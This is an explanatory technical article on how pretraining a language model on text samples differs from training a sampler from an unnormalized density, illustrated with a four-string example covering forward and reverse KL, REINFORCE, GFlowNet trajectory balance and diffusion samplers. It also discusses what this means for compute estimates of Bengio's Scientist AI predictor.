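# Pretraining on data and training a sampler on an unnormalized density: how they differ and what this means for comparing their compute

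## Two ways of being given a distribution

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every object in some collection, such as all English sentences under a certain length or all arrangements of the atoms in a molecule. Much of machine learning consists of training a model, usually a neural network, to reproduce a distribution, called the target distribution. A good model of English produces each kind of sentence about as often as English writers do, and a good model of a molecule produces each arrangement about as often as it occurs in the molecule.

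A learner can receive its target distribution in two common forms. The first is a set of samples, which are objects drawn at random from the target, without their probabilities. The second is an unnormalized density, a function R(x) that is proportional to the probability of any candidate x, with an unknown constant of proportionality. Language models learn from samples, in the form of a very large amount of training text. Chemists who simulate a molecule have an unnormalized density instead, because they can compute the energy of any arrangement of its atoms and get R(x) from that energy, but they have no set of correctly distributed arrangements to learn from.

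Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, distinguishes "generative modelling", which learns from a large dataset whose distribution is unknown, from "sampling", which starts from a mathematical expression for the density and has little or no data. Sampling has a precise aim, which is to draw exactly from the target distribution. The aim of producing things "similar to the training data" is much vaguer, since the model most faithful to a dataset is one that merely repeats it. Both tasks now use the same kinds of neural network, which can give the impression that the same amount of compute achieves the same result in each.

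### One target, described twice

A small example has four objects, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, to which R assigns the weights 1, 1, 2 and 4. To turn the weights into probabilities, we divide each weight by their sum, which is called the normalizing constant and written Z. Here Z = 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8.

A learner with samples never sees those numbers. It sees something like this list of sixteen draws:

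11, 11, 10, 01, 11, 10, 11, 00, 11, 10, 11, 11, 01, 10, 11, 11

| String x | Weight R(x) | Probability R(x)/Z | Times in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 1/2 | 9 |

The frequencies in the list are close to the target probabilities but don't match them exactly. 00 appeared once, though it would appear twice on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a beginner's guide, calls it an important and often misunderstood point that samples follow their distribution only in the aggregate. Estimating the probabilities from the list is called density estimation.

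A learner with the density can compute R for any string it chooses. Each computation is called a density evaluation, or an energy call in physics papers. Researchers often work with the logarithm of R instead. *Flow Sampling* (Havens, Karrer and Shaul, 2026) writes the target as exp(r(x))/Z, where r is the reward in reinforcement learning or the negative of the energy in physics, and notes that evaluating r often takes a lot of computation.

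Two look-ups establish that 11 is exactly four times as probable as 00. Sixteen draws could only give an estimate of that ratio, which was nine. But a look-up gives no information about strings the learner has not looked up, and a score can't be converted into a probability without knowing the total of all the scores. A score of 4 is half of the probability if the total is 8, but only a millionth of it if the total is four million. Samples give only rough estimates of ratios, but most of them come from the regions that hold most of the probability.

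With four strings, the learner can add up the weights. With strings of 100 binary digits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Text has even more candidates. One small language model in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens (words and pieces of words), so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible passages of just twenty tokens. Some formulas allow a shortcut. If R is a product of separate factors, one for each digit, then Z is a product of small sums. The four weights above already lack that structure, as do most hard targets.

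### Bayes' rule and the missing constant

Unnormalized densities arise whenever someone reasons backwards from data to explanations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data D:

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior. In astronomy, for example, if sources are spread evenly through space, the prior for an event's distance grows with the square of the distance (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*).

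The denominator P(D) is the hard part to compute. It sums prior times likelihood over every hypothesis, so it plays the role of Z. The numerator involves only one hypothesis and can usually be computed once that hypothesis is stated precisely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposes an AI design called Scientist AI, illustrates the difference with wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability that it rained given wet grass depends on snow, sleet, sprinklers and anything else that might have wet the grass. Dax and colleagues likewise describe the sum (an integral when the hypotheses vary continuously) as generally hard to compute.

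The distribution over the four strings can also be read as a posterior, if each string names a theory. The Scientist AI paper proposes a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. All four theories are two bits long, so each gets a prior of 1/4. Suppose the data have probability 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 under the four theories. Prior times likelihood is then 0.025, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 0.2, gives 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 as before. Multiplying the four products by 40 recovers the weights 1, 1, 2 and 4. The scale of R is arbitrary because rescaling R multiplies Z by the same factor and leaves the distribution unchanged.

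The classical way to draw samples from such a density is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), whose first version, the Metropolis algorithm, dates from the early 1950s. It is a random walk through the candidates. From the current candidate x, the algorithm proposes a small random change to some x′ and computes the ratio R(x′)/R(x). If the ratio is at least 1, the walk moves to x′. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and stays at x if it doesn't move. Z would divide both scores, so it cancels and the algorithm doesn't need it. For the four strings, the change could be flipping one random digit. A proposed move from 11 to 10 is then accepted half the time, because R falls from 4 to 2, and the move back is always accepted. Over a long walk, the visits settle into the proportions 1 : 1 : 2 : 4. The walk may have to be very long, because each step depends on the one before and,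 as Gabrié explains, small steps rarely cross the low-probability region between two distant high-probability ones. In simulations of protein folding, the walk stays stuck in half-folded shapes, and reaching the folded shape this way is essentially impossible in practice.

An MCMC run also serves only one posterior, so new data require a new run. Amortization moves most of the computing to the start by training a neural network once, over many possible questions, so that it can then answer each one quickly. Radev and Schmitt (2023) report that answers from *BayesFlow*, a software library for this kind of inference, typically take well under one second. If training takes T units of compute, an MCMC run takes m per question and the network takes c, the network uses less compute in total after T/(m − c) questions. Its answers are approximate, and their quality depends on how well the training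 went. A network that draws approximate samples from a target in this way is called an amortized sampler, or "sampler" for short. Amortization doesn't specify how the network learns the target, which requires a measure of error.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Write p for the target and q for the model. There are two versions, because the formula is not symmetric:

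Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Both sums run over all x, and both divergences are zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, both are measured in bits, and forward KL is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q rather than for p.

In practice, they differ in what a learner needs to reduce them. Forward KL equals Σ p(x) log p(x) minus Σ p(x) log q(x). The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is the average of log q(x) over draws from the target. The learner can therefore reduce forward KL by raising the second term, which takes only samples and the model's own probabilities, not the value of p(x). This is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model to data. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers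 with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) also spells out this equivalence.

For reverse KL, substitute R(x)/Z for p(x):

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log R(x)] + log Z

The average is now over the model's own samples. The unknown log Z does not depend on the model, so the learner can drop it. The remaining terms require density evaluations but no samples from the target.

The two versions can give very different values. If a model gives 10 and 11 a probability of 1/2 each and never produces 00 or 01, its reverse KL is half a bit, but its forward KL is infinite because the target produces strings that the model never does. Reverse KL penalizes such omissions only mildly, which contributes to mode collapse, where a sampler covers only part of its target. For a target with two separate peaks and a model that can form only one, the paper on score matching shows that minimizing forward KL puts the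 model's peak between the two, while minimizing reverse KL puts it on one of them.

In both cases, the loss alone doesn't show how far a learner is from the lowest possible value. For the four strings, the minimum forward loss is 1.75 bits, the entropy of the target (its average unpredictability). A learner that scores 2 bits is a quarter of a bit above that minimum, but calculating the gap requires the entropy. With log Z dropped, the minimum reverse loss is −log Z, here −3. The lopsided model above scores −2.5, and calculating its gap requires Z.

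### Neither kind of access contains the other

For four strings, we can convert either description into the other. We can estimate the probabilities from enough draws, and we can make draws using the table of weights. For large collections, either conversion can be infeasible.

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes a generator, which turns random bits into a draw from the distribution, from an evaluator, which takes a candidate and returns its exact probability. It studies distributions generated by a very simple circuit, in which each output bit is the OR of at most k random input bits. Producing a draw is trivial. But for k of three or more, the circuit can be built so that the probability of one particular output reveals how many assignments satisfy a chosen logical formula. Counting those assignments is a very hard problem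 (#P-hard), so computing the probability is at least as hard. The paper also gives an algorithm that reconstructs the circuit from draws alone, efficiently when k is small. An algorithm can therefore learn to reproduce such a distribution and still be unable to compute the probability of a given output.

Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, proved the converse: there are distributions whose probabilities a learner can efficiently learn to compute, but which no feasible generator can even approximate. Naor's evaluator returns normalized probabilities, so the missing Z cannot be the whole difficulty of sampling. A learner given Z might still not know where the probability is concentrated. Both results concern specially built distributions, and they prove that such gaps can occur, but not that they do occur with text or with any given posterior.

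Text comes only as samples. The C4 corpus, a standard training collection that Scheibner and colleagues used, derives from more than 365 million internet documents. None is labelled with its probability, and nobody has a formula for calculating it. A trained language model returns a probability for any passage, but that is q, the model's estimate. From such estimates, Scheibner and colleagues could get only an upper bound on the entropy of English. The bound kept falling as they gave the models more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and for some kinds of writing it showed no sign of levelling off.

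A posterior over theories is the reverse case. We can in principle calculate prior times likelihood for any given theory, but we have no corpus to train on, because nobody sampled the theories in libraries in proportion to their posterior probability.

Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero and elsewhere, is a design for an AI that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, a predictor that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, given a prior and a dataset of statements. Much of that dataset would be the text that language models already train on, so the predictor has samples of what people wrote. The posterior, however, is over the hidden facts and explanations behind the writing, and the predictor has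 no samples of those. In an interview that Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio said of the cost relative to ordinary training, "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different". Ordinary pretraining uses its compute on samples from its target distribution, and no such samples are available for the posterior, so the claim that the two need similar compute requires an argument.

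## What samples supply: how pretraining learns from text

Pretraining is the long first stage in building a language model, in which a neural network learns to predict text that people have written. It reduces the forward KL divergence. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives two reasons for choosing this divergence: it splits into one term per token, and a learner can minimize it using only samples.

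### From forward KL to maximum likelihood

Write θ for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and q_θ for the distribution that the network defines. Changing θ can't alter the target's entropy, so that term drops out of forward KL and leaves the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −Σ p(x) log q_θ(x)

Here p(x) is only the weight in an average, which N draws x₁, …, x_N from p are enough to estimate:

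L(θ) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log q_θ(xᵢ)

Minimizing the right-hand side finds the parameters that make the observed draws most probable, which is maximum likelihood. The right-hand side does not contain the target's formula or its normalizing constant.

The model has a normalizing constant too. If the network gave each whole passage an arbitrary positive score, then log q_θ would involve a sum over all possible passages. Language models avoid this with the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a passage as a product:

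q_θ(x) = q_θ(first token) × q_θ(second token, given the first) × …

At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the vocabulary of 100,278 tokens mentioned earlier, a twenty-token passage takes twenty sums of 100,278 terms each, instead of one sum over 10¹⁰⁰ passages. Taking the logarithm then turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this convenience to the logarithm. Up to rescaling, the logarithmic loss is the only score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome and that only the true distribution optimizes.

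Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave "chocolate" after "I really like", do the same for the other tokens, and average the results.

### The four strings, bit by bit

To see what this loss recovers, we can apply it to the sixteen draws from the four-string target, treating each binary digit as a token. The model then has three probabilities to learn: that the first digit is 1, that the second is 1 when the first is 0, and that the second is 1 when the first is 1.

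| Quantity | Count in the list | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit is 1 | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Second digit is 1, after a 1 | 9 of 13 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Second digit is 1, after a 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Counting gives the maximum-likelihood estimates. If the model assigns probability a to a first digit of 1, the first digits of the list add −13 log a − 3 log(1 − a) to the loss. The derivative is zero where 13/a = 3/(1 − a), which gives a = 13/16. Multiplying the estimates along the string 11 gives 13/16 × 9/13 = 9/16, the frequency of 11 in the list. The last row is the least accurate because only three draws begin with 0.

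On those sixteen draws, the fitted model has an average loss of 1.59 bits. That is below the target's entropy of 1.75 bits because the model has fitted some chance features of the draws along with the target. On fresh draws its loss would average 1.79 bits, so its true forward KL is about 0.04 bits. Training loss can therefore make a model look better than it is, so researchers measure loss on held-out samples, which are kept out of training.

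Counting does not work for real text because almost every long passage occurs only once. Neural networks avoid this problem by representing tokens as points in a continuous space. As Baptista and colleagues explain, this lets the model interpolate, and so predict what follows a passage that is not in its training data.

### An unbiased gradient at any stage

A network with billions of parameters has no closed-form answer like 13/16. Training proceeds in small steps, each guided by the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss changes fastest. Because p does not depend on θ, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients for single samples:

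∇L(θ) = −Σ p(x) ∇log q_θ(x)

The mean gradient over a random batch of samples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. The estimate from any one batch may be off, but the errors average to zero over random batches.

The first digit of the four strings is an example. Let the model's probability of a 1 be a = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the parameter to train. For a draw whose first digit is b, the derivative of the loss (in natural logarithms) with respect to s is a − b. At the start, s = 0 and a = 0.5, so three quarters of draws give −0.5 and one quarter give +0.5. The average over draws is −0.25, which equals the full gradient, a − 0.75. Later in training, when a = 0.7, the two values are −0.3 and +0.7, and their average over draws is −0.05, which also equals the full gradient.

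The gradient estimate is unbiased whether the network is untrained or nearly finished. Its only error is sampling noise. In this example, a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.43, and averaging over a batch of 10,000 independent draws reduces this to 0.004.

Baptista and colleagues note that developers of commercial models filter their data, delete duplicates and adjust the balance of prose, code and mathematics to improve benchmark results. A random batch then gives an unbiased gradient for the curated collection, whose distribution differs slightly from that of all human text.

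### What each passage brings

Samples also direct training to the regions where the target has probability. Over many draws, each region appears in proportion to its probability, so common constructions get most of the training and near-impossible ones get almost none. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nearly all the probability lay on one unknown string of 100 binary digits. A single draw would almost certainly reveal the string, while a learner that could only look up the weights of individual strings would need about 6 × 10²⁹ look-ups on average to find it.

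Text also stays the same while the model changes. Developers can collect and clean a corpus once, then pretrain any number of models on it without having them generate any text. Baptista and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers and those that score well are made more probable. That objective is an average over the model's own output, whose distribution changes with every update, so the model has to generate new sequences throughout training.

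A passage of 4,097 tokens provides 4,096 training signals, because the model can predict each token after the first from those before it, and the text contains the answer every time. That answer is the token the writer used, which is a draw from the right distribution, though another token might have served as well. Since all the earlier tokens are already known, a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) can compute the 4,096 predictions in parallel, whereas generating the same passage would take it 4,096 steps, one after another. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues, which means about 15 trillion predictions with known answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

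Nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token passages are gibberish. People produced the few that make sense, often after a long search. A published proof may come after months of failed attempts, and a working program after many that crashed. The corpus contains the results, and the training run uses compute only to learn to predict them, token by token. The compute budget for pretraining leaves out the human labour that produced the text. Pretraining benefits greatly from that labour, while a learner with only a density does not.

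### Held-out loss as a yardstick

A held-out sample costs one pass through the model and gives an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy loss. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits that loss into the entropy of human writing and an excess, which is the forward KL. The loss alone doesn't reveal how much of it is excess. But the entropy is the same for every model tested on the same text, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another:

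L(model A) − L(model B) = KL(p‖A) − KL(p‖B)

Researchers can therefore measure exactly how much one model improves on another, apart from sampling noise, without knowing how far either is from perfect.

In November 2026 OpenAI published such measurements for its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested after pretraining only, on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

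Two days later the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity itself went from about 2% to about 14%. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

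The exact shape of the curve may be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Losses per token are hard to compare when the tokens differ. The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Even so, the post calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, after almost three years in which pretraining loss had barely changed.

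The measure is also accepted outside OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of OpenAI's rival Anthropic and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's reservations are about using it to limit AI development. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the capability added by reinforcement learning, which can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

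Loss can also exaggerate a defect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. This is because forward KL has no upper limit on the penalty for leaving out something the target contains. Held-out loss still works well for comparing how closely two models fit a body of text, which is all it is defined to measure.

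It is harder to say how much compute a given loss requires. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, though Raschka would have liked to see it against training compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one explanation of the 2026 drop, which is that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then scaled up with computing power it had not been using. If that is right, part of the drop came from using more compute and part from methods that reach the same loss with less. The public data don't separate the two. Because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach any fixed loss, an estimate of the compute used in ordinary training is meaningful only for a specified loss and date.

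### Where samples fall short

Every corpus is finite. Baptista and colleagues cite an estimate that the web holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of human-written text and that training will need all of it between 2026 and 2032. Finite corpora also miss rare events, a problem that arises long before the supply of text runs out. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per draw is absent from a million independent draws 37% of the time. Even with just the four strings, a list of sixteen draws has a 12% chance of containing no 00. Counting would then give 00 a probability of zero, and the fitted model's forward KL would be infinite even though its loss on the list would be low.

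Neural networks rarely assign unseen text a probability of exactly zero, but the data don't determine what probability they do assign. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) states formally that maximum likelihood places no direct constraint on the model outside the samples it was fitted to. The model's behavior there depends on how the network generalizes. Rare contexts that do appear in the data have a milder version of the same problem, because the loss weights each context by its frequency. A model can be badly wrong about a context that appears once in a million passages with almost no increase in its average loss.

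Learning can also fail for a computational reason, even when samples are plentiful. Kearns and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that no efficient algorithm can learn certain distributions from samples. One of their constructions uses noisy parities. For example, each sample might be a string of 100 random binary digits followed by one extra digit. The extra digit is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, except that it is flipped at random one time in ten.

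A few thousand draws contain more than enough information to identify the subset, but finding it is hard. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and a guess that is wrong by even one position predicts the extra digit no better than a coin toss, so the loss gives little indication of how to improve a guess. A model that has not found the subset has a loss of one full bit on the extra digit, against a minimum of 0.47, and its gradient is unbiased but almost useless. Ordinary linear algebra would solve the problem quickly if there were no noise, but nobody knows a fast method for the noisy version.

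Kearns and colleagues also built hard distributions from cryptographic functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The web contains roughly similar data, such as lists of passwords beside their hashes, and probably no amount of pretraining would teach a model how the two are related. Most text is evidently easier to learn, since loss has fallen so much in pretraining. But this is an empirical fact about text, and the algebra of maximum likelihood does not guarantee that other targets will be as easy to learn.

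Even a model that learned perfectly would reproduce only the distribution that the samples came from. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer some question in a given context give the same wrong answer. A model with zero forward KL gives that answer 70% of the time in that context, and more text of the same kind would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. Knowing the truth often helps to predict text, and a prompt that resembles a careful textbook will produce better answers than one that resembles a forum argument. But in each case the model gives the probability that a writer would put the answer next, which is different from the probability that the answer is true.

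## How a sampler is trained from a density alone

A learner that has only the function R has no passages to predict, so it has to propose candidates, compute R for each one, and use the scores to correct its own probabilities. Most training methods for samplers repeat this loop many times. They differ mainly in where the candidates come from and how they turn a score into a correction.

### One training update

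A sampler that writes a string one digit or token at a time can compute q(x) the same way a language model does. In one update, the sampler draws a string x and a separate program computes R(x). The training code then compares log q(x) with log R(x) and adjusts the sampler's parameters.

One standard adjustment follows the gradient of the reverse KL. Write c(x) = log q(x) − log R(x), so that the reverse KL equals Σ q(x) c(x) + log Z. A small change in the parameters alters both q(x) and c(x), while R and Z stay the same:

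∇KL(q‖p) = Σ c(x) ∇q(x) + Σ q(x) ∇log q(x)

The right-hand sum is zero, because each of its terms equals ∇q(x) and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. In the remaining sum, we can write ∇q(x) as q(x) ∇log q(x), which turns it into an average over the sampler's own draws:

∇KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) c(x) ∇log q(x)

A single draw x therefore gives an unbiased estimate, c(x) ∇log q(x). Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, and reinforcement learning researchers call it REINFORCE. Pretraining also uses the vector ∇log q(x), and every update moves along it to make an observed passage more probable. When the sampler is trained from a density, the update multiplies this vector by −c(x), which makes x more or less probable depending on the sign of c(x). The estimate doesn't use the gradient of R, so R can be any program that returns a positive number.

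The four strings show why this estimate is noisy. Suppose the sampler starts uniform, with q = 1/4 for every string, and training changes only s, the parameter from the pretraining example that controls the first digit. The derivative of log q(x) with respect to s is +0.5 for strings that begin with 1 and −0.5 for the others. In base-2 logarithms, c is −2 for 00 and 01, −3 for 10 and −4 for 11. Multiplying the derivative by c gives +1, +1, −1.5 and −2, with an average of −0.375. Training moves against the gradient, so on average s rises and the probability of a first 1 moves from 0.5 towards the correct 0.75.

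But the standard deviation of a single draw is 1.39, nearly four times the average. All four values of c are negative, so drawing any string makes it more probable, even 00, which is already twice as probable as it should be. The average is correct only because drawing 11 causes a larger change than drawing 00.

Adding a suitable constant to c removes much of this noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because Σ q(x) ∇log q(x) is zero. If we add log₂ Z = 3, the four products become −0.5, −0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their average is still −0.375, but the standard deviation falls to 0.22, so the same accuracy takes about 1/41 as many draws. Without this constant, multiplying all the weights by 1,024 would raise the standard deviation to 6.4, even though the target distribution would stay the same.

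*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) describes the usual way to reduce this noise, which is to subtract a baseline from c, such as its average over a batch or a running average over many batches. A baseline can't remove the noise that comes from real differences between candidates. If log R varies by hundreds between candidates, a few draws dominate each batch.

### GFlowNets and trajectory balance

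Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are samplers that build an object through a sequence of actions, such as adding fragments to a molecule. Researchers at Mila introduced them in 2021. A GFlowNet is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find the object with the highest score.

Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, start from the equation that a perfect sampler satisfies for every x, which is Z q(x) = R(x). Taking logarithms of both sides and squaring the difference gives a loss:

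Loss(x) = (log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

This is the loss proposed in *Trajectory balance* (2022), for the case where each object can be built in only one way. Since log Z is not known in advance, it is learned as an extra parameter along with the network. If the loss is zero for every x, then Z q(x) = R(x) for every x. Because the q(x) sum to 1, summing both sides over all x shows that the learned Z equals the sum of R(x), which is the true normalizing constant.

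The expression inside the square is the residual. For the uniform sampler, with Z at its true value of 8, the residuals in base 2 are as follows:

| String | log₂ Z | log₂ q | log₂ R | Residual | Sampler's probability | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 01 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

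A residual of 1 means the sampler produces the string twice as often as it should, so an update on 00 or 01 lowers that string's probability. An update on 10 changes nothing. An update on 11 raises its probability, because a residual of −1 means the string has half the probability it should have.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters is twice the residual times ∇log q(x). Its average over the sampler's own draws is exactly twice the reverse-KL gradient, because log Z only adds a constant to c. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues proved this equivalence for GFlowNets in general and showed that learning log Z amounts to keeping a running-average baseline.

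With the correct Z, the gradient noise also disappears as the sampler improves. Every residual is zero for a perfect sampler, so every draw gives a gradient of zero. In pretraining, even a perfect language model gets a nonzero gradient from most passages, and these gradients cancel only on average.

Until log Z settles, its error shifts every residual by the same amount. If training starts with log Z = 0, the four residuals are −2, −2, −3 and −4, and the updates push log Z up towards 2.75, the average of log₂ R − log₂ q over the uniform sampler's draws. This average, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), is below the true log Z by the reverse KL, which is 0.25 bits here, and the gap closes as the sampler improves. Whitammer and colleagues gave log Z a learning rate 100 times that of the network in their grid experiments, so that it would adapt quickly.

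Another option is to estimate log Z separately for each batch, as the batch average of log R − log q. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) notes that the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used a variant of this method in fine-tuning.

The loss needs one more term when several sequences of actions lead to the same object. Suppose a sampler builds unordered pairs of fragments. It can reach {A, B} by adding A and then B, or B and then A, but it can reach {A, A} in only one way. If training made the probability of each sequence proportional to R, the sampler would produce {A, B} twice as often as it should relative to {A, A}. The extra term divides R(x) among the sequences that lead to x, for instance by assigning half to each order of A and B. Text written from left to right has only one sequence per passage, so its loss doesn't need this term.

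### Candidates from other sources

Training is on-policy when the candidates are the sampler's own current draws, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. The reverse-KL gradient is an average over the sampler's distribution q, so if the candidates come from another distribution π, the training code has to multiply each term by the importance weight q(x)/π(x). *Generative Flow Networks* explains that the weighted estimate usually has high variance, which makes reverse KL less effective off-policy, and that trajectory balance doesn't need the weights.

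The four strings illustrate the advantage that *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes. Suppose a sampler produces 10 about a third of the time and 11 about two thirds, has learned Z = 6, and gives 00 a probability of only 0.001. Its residuals on its own draws are almost always close to zero, so on-policy training hardly changes it. Now suppose the training code picks strings uniformly and 00 comes up. The importance weight is 0.001/0.25 = 0.004, so 00 contributes very little to a reverse-KL update, even though it is the string the sampler is missing. The trajectory balance residual for 00 is about −7.4, which produces a large correction.

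Trajectory balance allows off-policy training because its loss reaches zero separately for each candidate. The perfect sampler minimizes the loss no matter how often each candidate appears, as long as every candidate appears sometimes. Researchers can therefore choose candidates that on-policy training would rarely reach. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (Sendera, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources, including noisier versions of the sampler, stored candidates from earlier in training, and objects found by an MCMC walk. The paper's own method searches locally around stored candidates, and it improved the samples on a variety of targets.

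Off-policy training doesn't specify which candidates to try. The proofs assume a training distribution that covers every candidate, but no run can visit 10³⁰ strings, so most of the target's probability may lie in regions the run has never sampled. Jain and colleagues hope that generalization will help. In their example, a sampler has found modes at three corners of a square, and a neural network might predict a fourth at the remaining corner. This depends on the target having such a pattern and on the network learning it.

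When the network can't fit the target perfectly, the result also depends on the shape of the loss and on the choice of candidates, because the training distribution determines which errors count most. Fawkes and Hartford show that replacing the square with other convex functions of the residual gives on-policy gradients that match those of other divergences. For forward KL, the function is e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1, where Δ is the residual in natural logarithms with the true Z. It grows exponentially when q is far too low and only linearly when q is too high. In their tests on a grid with separated peaks, samplers trained with this loss found more modes than those trained with the squared loss. However, e^(−Δ) is the importance weight p(x)/q(x), so a few candidates with very large weights can dominate an update.

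### A fixed function and moving candidates

R doesn't change during training, so a value of R(x) stays correct once computed. The training code can therefore store candidates and their scores in a replay buffer and reuse them. Only log q(x) needs recomputing, which takes one pass through the sampler's network. When R is slow to compute, this saves much of the computing time.

The candidates change as the sampler changes. An untrained sampler evaluates the density on near-random objects, and it produces better ones only as training on earlier scores improves it. In pretraining, by contrast, the batches of text come from the target distribution from the first update.

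The average loss is also hard to interpret because the candidates change with the sampler. For the uniform sampler, the average squared residual on its own draws is 0.75. A sampler that produces only 10 and 11, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and a learned Z of 6, averages zero even though it leaves out a quarter of the target's probability. The two averages cover different candidates, so comparing them doesn't show which sampler is better. Held-out loss in pretraining avoids this problem because every model predicts the same text.

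### Diffusion samplers

A diffusion model produces an object, such as an image or an arrangement of atoms, by starting from random noise and changing it in many small steps. In flow matching, a closely related method, the training code takes a sample X₁ from the dataset and random noise X₀, and mixes them into X_t = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁, where t is a random time between 0 and 1. The network receives X_t and t and learns to predict X₁ − X₀, the direction from the noise to the sample. Many pairs could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns the average direction. Following these average directions from fresh noise produces new samples from the target distribution.

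This regression needs target samples as endpoints, which a learner with only a density doesn't have. The learner can instead simulate complete paths with the current sampler and compute R at their endpoints. Sendera and colleagues explain that training can then minimize the reverse KL between the sampler's paths and those of an ideal process that ends in the target distribution. Gabrié points out that this is computationally demanding, because every update requires new paths and the training code must differentiate through all their steps. Trajectory balance also works on paths, but it avoids that differentiation and allows off-policy candidates, although its on-policy gradient tends to be noisier.

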